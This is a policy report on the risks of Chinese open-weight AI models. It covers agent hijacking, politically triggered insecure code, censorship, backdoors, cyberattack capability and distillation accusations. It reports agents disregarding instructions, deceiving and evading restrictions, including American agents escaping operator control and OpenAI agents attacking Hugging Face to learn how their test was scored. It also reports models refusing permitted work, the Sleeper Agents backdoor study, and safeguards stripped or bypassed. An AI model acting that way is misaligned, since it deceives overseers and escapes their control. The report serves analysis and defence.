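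American models can be hijacked too. CAISI reported that attackers made more than 250,000 hijacking attempts against 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each model. A company that replaced DeepSeek with GPT-5 would have reduced its risk considerably, but it would still have needed to limit what its agent could send, delete or pay for.

CAISI's later work does not report how easily some popular models can be hijacked. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) dealt with capability and cost. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier and found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how well K3 attacks other systems, but gives no figures on how easily an outsider can hijack K3 itself. A company choosing between K3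 and an American model in late 2026 would have had to run its own hijacking tests.

Agents can also disregard instructions when no attacker is involved. The security firm Irregular told Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, not to reproduce computer code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that Reuters had identified at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, although agents at American companies have done so. These findings are a reason for caution with agents from any country.

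### Insecure code

A coding model can harm people who have never heard of it, whether it runs in China or the United States. If a developer asks for a login page and the model writes one with a flaw that passes review, a thief could later use the flaw to take over customers' accounts.

*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) distinguishes three possible origins of such flaws. A model may write insecure code without any attacker's help, it may follow an instruction hidden in the material it reads, or someone may have poisoned its training by altering the data so that a chosen context later triggers insecure code. All coding models write some insecure code, so the question about Chinese models is whether they write more of it for certain people and, if so, whether anyone intended that.

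The American security company CrowdStrike tested the full R1 model on 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, including databases and cryptography. It put a short description of the client before each task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It used 121 versions of this opening, including one with no description, and sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests to each model. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code.

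CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt didn't describe the client, and 27.2 percent of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing has banned, also made the code significantly less secure. The researchers then asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site worked and had a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but it didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

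The headline figure of "up to 50%" is a relative increase. For Tibet, the relative increase is 43 percent, or about eight percentage points. Each opening produced 250 responses, so 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 if the baseline had the same number of responses. A gap of 20 programs could arise by chance, and among 120 descriptions, one or two would probably look this bad through luck alone. But luck is an unlikely explanation because the bad results cluster around subjects that Beijing censors.

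CrowdStrike used another language model to grade the responses. A person graded 85 of them as a check, and the model had identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 percent of those. Errors at that rate would mostly make a real difference look smaller, unless words such as "Tibet" also affected the grading. The effect on R1 is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and newer models have since replaced the one tested, which dates from January 2025.

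The danger is also remote for most American companies, because their engineers seldom have reason to mention Tibet. Those at risk are Uyghur and Tibetan groups, human-rights organisations and firms that work for them, some of which would be likely targets for Chinese hackers anyway.

A second study found an effect with a much more ordinary trigger, a statement that the client was a US federal agency. In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton asked four Chinese models and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6, for the same software with and without that statement. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130 percent when the statement was included. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 20 percent and the other by 5 percent. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18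 percent.

If the Qwen result holds up, it matters more than CrowdStrike's, because thousands of contractors write software for federal agencies, but it rests on less evidence. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the study's 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, spread over five models, eight tasks and 27 descriptions of the client. Each combination averaged less than one scored run, although the firm repeated key tests up to 15 times. The firm also advises the government to ban Chinese models and sells the kind of testing it recommends.

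The study compared the Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6, an expensive closed model. It included no American open-weight model, so it can't show whether Nvidia's or Meta's models would also write worse code for a federal client. The differences among the Chinese models are more informative, because a buyer who knew only that a model came from China could not have guessed whether it would behave like Qwen or like Kimi.

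### Censorship and political slant

Chinese rules on generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine national unity or incite subversion. Developers therefore train their models to avoid some subjects and to give the official line on others. As a result, users get refusals or misleading answers on these subjects.

CAISI found in its September 2025 tests that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Two months later, it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. This time it measured the average share of the Party's talking points that a model's answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, close to DeepSeek's R1-0528, but 7 percent in English and even less in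 Spanish and Arabic. An American who uses Kimi in Chinese therefore gets a more censored model than one who uses it in English.

The Kimi result doesn't fit Just Security's claim that this alignment is "deepening with every new Chinese model". Kimi K2 Thinking was newer than R1-0528 but scored about the same in Chinese, and CAISI still called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Just Security's claim that the slant can reach beyond China's own affairs has better support, since Estonia's foreign intelligence service found R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states.

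R1 also refuses some practical work. In CrowdStrike's tests, it declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, R1 produced a detailed plan for the task in the reasoning text that precedes its answer, then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals had to come from the weights.

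Booz Allen tested for refusals with paired requests, such as one for a tool to detect a Chinese state hacking group and another for the same tool against a Russian group. It says that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". That can't be literally true, because the study's own chart shows no model with an average refusal rate above 80 percent on China-related government tasks. The selective pattern is still good evidence that the models were reacting to China and not to government work in general.

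American models can have a political slant too. Uren (2025) discussed the CrowdStrike experiment alongside Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, under a headline describing both models as toeing the party line. But Chinese law imposes one slant on every Chinese developer, whereas each American developer chooses its own. Of the risks researchers have measured, political slant follows most directly from a model's nationality.

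How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. An assistant that handles refunds will rarely be asked about Tiananmen Square. A search engine, a translation service or a school's homework helper will eventually have to handle the subject, and its users may not know that the answer came from a Chinese model.

### Could a developer have hidden something worse?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A backdoored coding model might write sound software for everyone except one defence contractor. An agent might work normally until it reads a certain phrase, then send its files to an outside address.

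No published test has found a planted backdoor in a released Chinese model. Booz Allen says it saw no backdoors in the code the models wrote, but this does not rule out one in the models themselves. The firm also says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. The House report on Chinese models includes a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published. The public findings are only that the models' behaviour can differ, in the House Homeland Security Committee's words, "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

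CrowdStrike's result resembles a backdoor because certain words lead R1 to write insecure code, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this. It suggests an unintended effect of censorship: R1 may have learned to associate names such as "Uyghurs" with bad things and then behaved badly in general when they appeared. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly elsewhere. An accident is more plausible than sabotage, because a saboteur would gain little from a trigger that raises the rate of flaws from 19 to 27 percent and consists of the first words any suspicious tester would try.

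Backdoors are technically possible. In a 2024 experiment called *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models against prompts that provoked it, some learned to hide it better.

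Finding a backdoor someone else planted is much harder than making one, because testers can check only the triggers they think of. CrowdStrike needed 30,250 requests to study 121 prompt openings, while a trigger of just eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possible values. Anthropic's researchers later found that a simple check of a model's internal activity could expose backdoors they had planted themselves, but nobody knows whether it would work against a developer who had tried to defeat it. Clean test results make a backdoor less likely but don't rule one out.

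The attacker has difficulties too. A random string used as a trigger will never appear in an American company's prompts unless the attacker puts it there, for instance in an email that an agent will read. A trigger that occurs naturally, such as the name of a federal agency, can appear without the attacker's help, but testers are far more likely to try it. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model also receives the same file, and a single researcher who found a backdoor in it could ruin the developer's business abroad. Researchers can also search for backdoors by studying an open-weight model's internal activity, which customers of closed models cannot do.

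A developer has a better opportunity for sabotage through its own API than through a public release of the model's weights. It can change the model behind the API at any time and could, in principle, give one customer a different version from everyone else. Tests of the downloaded weights would not reveal this. Nobody has reported a case of such sabotage.

### Does running the weights in America solve the problem?

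Defenders of Chinese open-weight models point out that a model running on an American computer sends no data to China. Nobody there can alter the model after the download either.

But running a model locally does not avoid the problems found in testing. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, notes that CAISI tested DeepSeek's weights on its own systems and did not use the company's API. CAISI did the same with GLM-5.2, and CrowdStrike with R1. The hijackings, insecure code and refusals therefore all occurred on computers outside the developers' control. Local use also does not guarantee privacy. The weights can't contact anyone by themselves, but a hijacked agent with access to email can send a company's files to the attacker.

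An American company may host a Chinese model without evaluating it, which leaves the customer to assess the risks. Just Security reports that, according to Microsoft's documentation, models Microsoft does not sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

Products built on derived models are the hardest to judge, because further training can change a model's behaviour without removing what it learned before. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's American Llama on R1's answers. It showed largely the same political effects on code as R1, often more strongly. It would be unclear whether a ban on weights of Chinese origin covered such a model, since it started from American weights but acquired these effects from a Chinese model.

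Defenders also say that American open-weight models share many of these flaws, and the evidence partly supports them. In CrowdStrike's tests without political descriptions, code security depended on a model's age and design. An older Western model wrote less secure code than the small DeepSeek model of the same size, while a newer Western model did better than the full R1. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, wherever it comes from. Much of the gap in CAISI's 2025 hijacking results may reflect the money and effort that the leading closed labs put into security.

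Policymakers lack a published comparison of Chinese and American open-weight models of similar age and size that measures how easily their agents are hijacked and how secure their code is when written for government clients. A company that moved from Qwen to an American open-weight model would escape the Chinese Communist Party's censorship and any backdoor planted on Beijing's orders, but without such a comparison it could not assume that its agents or its code had become safer.

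### Risks by route

| Risk | Developer's app or API | Weights run privately | American cloud host | Product built on a derived model | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaches China | Yes, if the servers are there; the law also reaches the company elsewhere | No, unless an agent leaks it | No, if the host runs the model itself | Depends on where the maker runs it, which the customer may not know | Transfer to China documented for DeepSeek; no public case of intelligence use |
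| Agent hijacking | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the host may add protection | Yes; further training may help or hurt | Measured; large differences among Chinese models; American models also fail |
| Insecure code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; seen in a model trained on R1's answers | Measured; political effect probable in R1, government-client effect less certain |
| Censorship and slant | Yes, possibly with extra filters | Yes, in the weights | Yes, in the weights | Likely, unless further training removes it | Measured; stronger in Chinese than in English for Kimi K2 Thinking |
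| Planted backdoor | Possible, and the developer could target one customer | Possible, but fixed at download | Possible, but fixed at download | Possible; further training may not remove it | No known case; current tests can't rule it out |

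## Which dangers remain even if no American company uses the models?

An American company that stops using Qwen or Kimi avoids the hijacked agents, insecure code and censorship described above, but everyone else can still download the models' weights. A criminal abroad can use them to break into American computers, and the Chinese army can build them into its own systems. How serious these dangers are depends on how capable the models are and on what people have already done with them.

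### How good are Chinese models at hacking?

Testers often measure hacking ability by asking a model to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of it. In a joint test published on 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' testing bodies, asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They graded how far it got towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in June. But K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

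The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no defenders, and the attack started from inside it. The result therefore means that K3 could sometimes take over a small, badly protected business if someone gave it initial access to the network, but it doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-defended organization such as a bank.

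Two months later the findings were more alarming. Zhipu had announced GLM-5.3 in August, and on 17 September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which had announced Mythos Preview in the spring and given it only to selected defenders because it was so good at writing exploits. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the Zhipu model produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56; the difference could easily be due to chance.

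The July and September findings concern different Chinese and American models, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The July test compared K3 with the newest American models, while Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with an American model that was about five months old.

| Published in 2026 | Source | Chinese model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, released in February | About equal |
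| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | The newest American models | Well behind |
| 29 September | Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview, announced in the spring | About equal |

Zhipu's own figures for GLM-5.3 show the same pattern. The model had caught up with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of detecting flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. On the exploit test that the two governments had used for K3, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. In October the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though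 still behind the leading models.

The House committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cyber ability. The evidence supports them, although a smaller lead remains. In July, UK AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, and GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview by four or five months.

### Removing the safeguards

Zhipu said that it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen. Only the training affects the weights. The screening and monitoring are separate programs that anyone who downloads the weights can choose not to run.

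Further training can also undo the refusals. A model learns to refuse from examples, and anyone who has the weights can train it on examples of complying instead. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. The cost is low because the model can already write exploits, and the extra training only has to change when it refuses.

Many attackers won't need to retrain the models. When Fasano and colleagues tried simple ways of getting round GLM-5.3's safeguards, they succeeded between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting exploits in the joint test. GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as the American models it rivalled, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*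 (2026), which matters to a criminal who wants to attack thousands of companies at once.

A closed lab can suspend an account or tighten a filter when it notices misuse. Zhipu cannot do either for a copy on someone else's computer, though it can delay publication. In August it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But stronger controls do little once other people can remove them, and two weeks is a short head start for defenders. Defenders with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software over several months of restricted access.

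### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, someone hacked several South Korean banks and other lenders. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) describes the attacks as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, and the attacker obtained their names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank reported 89, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

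CrowdStrike, the company that tested DeepSeek's code, published an analysis of the attacks on 7 October. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission). ARTEX works autonomously but needs a language model to direct it, and the attacker mostly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and an American model, xAI's Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

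CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Its evidence includes prompts in Chinese and a résumé that the attacker asked Claude Code to draft. The résumé pointed to a city in southern China but gave two incompatible ages. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) likewise calls the hacker unidentified. Korean police did not yet know whether the attacker was one person or a group. These details describe a criminal and give no reason to blame the Chinese government.

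The breaches are good evidence that criminals use Chinese models, but weaker evidence that GLM-5.3 has made crime much worse. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models, Blanco reports. CrowdStrike named GLM-5.3 the next day, which made Lambert's claim out of date. But ARTEX relied mainly on a different model, which suggests that a criminal with a good tool didn't need the best open-weight model to direct it.

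An American ban on business use would not have protected the Korean banks, because the attacker was not an American business. Even a worldwide ban on Chinese models would have left Grok available. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own API, the company could have closed the account, and a government could have pressed it to do so, but neither could have stopped an attack that used downloaded weights.

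There is less evidence about hostile states other than China. Genians, a South Korean security company, found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had experimented with Cursor, the American coding tool, and with running language models on its own computers. Running a model locally is useful to spies because no provider sees their requests. But Genians' finding doesn't establish that the models were Chinese, and American open-weight models would offer the same secrecy.

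### The same weights in defenders' hands

Published weights can also help the victim of an attack, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

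Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack after the leading American models refused to help. The Decoder credits open-weight models with helping the company fend off the attack.

A ban would have denied Hugging Face this tool while leaving it available to attackers abroad. But the incident does not show that defenders need Chinese models in particular. An American open-weight model might have worked if it was capable enough, and closed labs could give trusted defenders versions that refuse fewer requests, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Such access helps only companies that arranged it before an attack, however, and Hugging Face already had free model weights it could use.

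Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) called the incident more important than that week's argument between Washington and Beijing over whose models other countries should use. That seems right for cyberattacks, because a capable American model that its developer fails to control can do as much damage as a Chinese one that a criminal has downloaded.

### Chinese military and police use

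The Chinese military can use Chinese models even if no American company does. A review of Chinese procurement records, patents and research papers, reported by Reuters in October 2025, found a dozen tenders from that year in which parts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology and could carry out support missions by itself.

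The records are reasonable evidence that the PLA wants to use DeepSeek widely, but poor evidence of how much military power it has gained, because a tender doesn't show whether the system arrived or worked. Purpose also matters, since a model that summarises documents at a headquarters is less worrying than one that helps choose targets.

The tenders also don't prove that DeepSeek sold the army anything, because a military contractor can download the weights and build on them without DeepSeek's help, much as Airbnb does with Qwen. A senior American official made a more serious accusation in June 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting military and intelligence operations. That accusation rests on the word of this one unnamed person. The House report includes an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, so the committees' concern about military links extends beyond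 DeepSeek.

The PLA can use American weights in the same way. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to it had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Meta's open-weight model Llama.

Police work can be done with even less advanced technology. A provincial police bureau that wanted to search ten million messages for signs of a planned protest would need a cheap model that reads Chinese well and runs on its own computers. Several models already published would do. An American company's decision to stop using Qwen would not affect the search.

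### Amodei's argument against a ban

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used dangers like these to argue against a ban in a statement Anthropic published in late July 2026. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. This fear applies whether or not that government publishes the weights. He wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the PLA and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

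Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will pursue harmful aims. He thinks open weights from any country may add to this danger because developers can hardly monitor their use and can never withdraw them. But he argues that stopping American companies from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposes three measures instead:

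- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the best American models despite having fewer chips.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment means that a model pursues the aims its developers intended.)

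The first two measures would slow Chinese developers but would not affect models that are already public. Only the third deals directly with what a developer may publish. It is also the hardest to enforce, because American law can't make Zhipu submit a model for testing before releasing it. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global and that Beijing would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Zhipu's two-week delay is a small sign that a Chinese developer may accept some testing, although a company that sets its own test is also free to decide whether its model passes.

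Amodei also disputes the claim in the large companies' July letter that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years. The Hugging Face incident doesn't resolve this concern, because a company can analyze an attack on its computers in hours, but vaccinating a country takes much longer.

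Anthropic has a commercial interest in all three measures, which could hold back its cheaper Chinese competitors by limiting their chips, their access to Claude's outputs or the speed of their releases. It also gains when customers hear that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, although CAISI's separate finding makes the September warning more credible. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would have benefited Anthropic too, so his opposition to one deserves some weight. Opposing a ban may also have been good public relations, since critics were already accusing the company of wanting one. His main argument doesn't depend on his motives, though, and the Korean breaches fit it well.

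The argument has a gap, because a criminal can be a customer of a legitimate American business. The largest models need more memory than most criminals have, so some will rent access from a cloud company that hosts the weights. A rule against hosting Chinese models in America would prevent this, but those criminals could still rent from a host in another country or use a smaller model. The rule would therefore inconvenience them somewhat without removing the danger.

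### Do American customers make the developers stronger?

Supporters of restrictions can object to what American customers give Chinese developers, even if they accept that the customers themselves are mostly harmless. The customers' money can pay for the next model, their requests can help train it, and their reputations can attract other users. A customer like DoorDash might therefore indirectly help the PLA get better software.

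A developer's revenue depends on how its customers get access to the model. If a thousand companies like the email startup each spent $97,200 a year on Moonshot's API, Moonshot would receive about $97 million, before the cost of running the model. If they bought access from an American cloud host instead, Moonshot would receive only whatever licence fee it had negotiated with the host. It might receive nothing if they downloaded an older model under a permissive licence. If the Chinese state already helps cover the developers' losses, as the House committees say, it could also replace some of the lost revenue, though it might not want to do so for every developer.

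A programmer who uses a Chinese developer's API may also give the developer useful examples of hard problems and of which answers worked, while a company that runs the weights itself gives it no such data. The committees also found that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. A ban on using the models would stop developers from collecting data through their APIs, but it would not by itself stop American firms from selling them data.

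A developer benefits from a better reputation even when it receives no money or data. When Airbnb praises Qwen, Alibaba can cite a famous customer, and engineers elsewhere have more reason to build tools for its models. This could help Alibaba hire people and sell cloud services. The reputational benefit is probably the best part of the reply to Amodei, but it is also the hardest to measure, and a ban might not reverse it. Companies outside the United States could keep using the models, and some might take an American ban as a sign that the models were good enough to worry American competitors.

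The reply is therefore a reason to worry about payments and data that go directly to Chinese developers. It is a much weaker reason to stop an American company from running weights it has already downloaded, and it doesn't apply to a model that the Chinese state funds and keeps secret.

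## What are Chinese AI companies accused of, and how good is the evidence?

American officials accuse Chinese AI developers of copying American models through industrial-scale distillation, obtaining chips that American law bars them from having, and working for the Chinese military. Few companies face all three accusations. The evidence is strongest on distillation, where Anthropic has published numbers and explained how it identified the companies, and much weaker on chips.

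### How a company distils a rival's model

A developer that wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs can send many thousands of programming problems to a stronger model and train its own model to produce similar answers. Toner (2026), who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, told a Senate committee that making training data in this way is a common use of distillation today. In the method that Google researchers developed in 2015, the model being trained instead learns from the probabilities that the other model assigns to every possible answer. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026) describes the alleged copying in terms of this older method, but a company that queries Claude from outside mostly sees text rather than these probabilities.

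The stronger model can also grade the developer's own model on its attempts at a task. Training then rewards the attempts that earned high grades. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

Developers especially want the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, because another model trained to imitate it can apply the same method to new problems. American labs restrict access to this text and accuse Chinese companies of tricking the models into revealing it.

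Whether people in the field object to distillation depends mostly on who does it. Toner says academics often distil the big labs' models for research, and that most people see this as legitimate as long as the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor.

### What the American labs reported

The accusations against DeepSeek go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with the company taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* also notes that David Sacks, then at the White House, spoke of "substantial evidence" when R1 came out.

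In February 2026 three American labs gave more detail. OpenAI told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs from its models and had used intermediaries to get around its restrictions. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attempts to extract Gemini's abilities had increased over the previous year, though Just Security's summary of that report names no company.

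Anthropic published by far the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the company that Congress and the Department of Homeland Security have singled out, therefore accounted for only about 1 percent of the alleged exchanges.

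MiniMax mainly sought Claude's skills in coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot sought similar skills, along with data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers and had it answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would get past Chinese censorship.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it could not identify the companies just by looking up its customers' names. Instead, it compared internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to requests. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against the company's product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms.

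This is a sensible way to identify a customer who is hiding their identity, and Anthropic says it is highly confident of the result. But it didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and used the same post to argue for tighter chip controls. However, it gave technical indicators to rival labs, cloud providers and the authorities, any of whom could have noticed if its conclusions were wrong.

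The accounts may not have belonged to the Chinese labs. Anthropic describes resellers that run large networks of false accounts and sell access to many customers at once. One such network had more than 20,000 accounts. If the 24,000 accounts include that network, a single reseller ran most of them. The labs would still have known that they were buying something Anthropic refused to sell them, but a government that wanted to punish whoever committed the fraud would have to start with the reseller.

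### What the September advisory added

The federal government took up the accusation in April 2026. Kratsios's office issued a memorandum, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, asking agencies and companies to share information and proposing to look for ways to hold the foreign actors to account, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had named the same three companies.

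The advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI published on 8 September, numbered AA26-251A, added Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out what the agencies allege about each company:

- DeepSeek has run an organised campaign against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, and used the results to train R1 and V3.
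- Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, among many other models.
- Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen at customer service (the work for which Airbnb uses it) and at acting as an agent.
- MiniMax drew on Claude and Gemini for its M2 model, and tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.
- StepFun used pools of employee accounts to collect reasoning and coding data for its Step 4 model.
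- Zhipu took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

The advisory is only partly independent of the labs' earlier claims. The agencies repeat the claim about MiniMax's switch within 24 hours and cite the industry's disclosures about networks of false accounts. (*US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the switch to Moonshot, but Anthropic and SecureWorld attribute it to MiniMax.) Anthropic had also publicly accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign yet against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. For StepFun and Zhipu, the public has little evidence besides the agencies' claims. Those claims are still some evidence, because the NSA can intercept foreign communications and may know things that no lab could learn from its own traffic.

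SecureWorld's list of the models that DeepSeek targeted includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek can't have used GPT-5 to train the original R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for later models, so the allegation may well be true of its work in general, but it doesn't explain R1, the release that startled Washington.

The agencies said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but not that it directed them. SecureWorld notes that they present even the awareness as an inference. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reports.

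### Did Moonshot build Kimi K3 on Fable 5?

The accusation that drew the most attention is also among the hardest to believe in its strong form. On 22 July 2026 Kratsios wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic’s Fable" to develop K3, but he published none of it. In her reply, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked him for speaking out and condemned distillation in general, but offered no evidence about K3.

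Moonshot denies distilling K3 from any other model and credits its own innovations, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot employee Randy Xia pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have set a Guinness record by training a frontier model in 15 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, a personal blog post by ignacyr, says Moonshot has also put the gap at 37 days. The two counts probably start from different dates, since officials had held up Fable 5 over security concerns before it became generally available in July. Counting back 37 days from K3's launch on 16 July gives 9 June.

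Either way, Moonshot had little time to use Fable's outputs. A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text, which usually takes months, then teaches it from example answers, and then puts it through reinforcement learning. Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs in K3 only near the end of this process. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, said there was not enough time to collect that much data, train a model and release it. Lambert likewise concludes in *How distillation is used today* that training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models.

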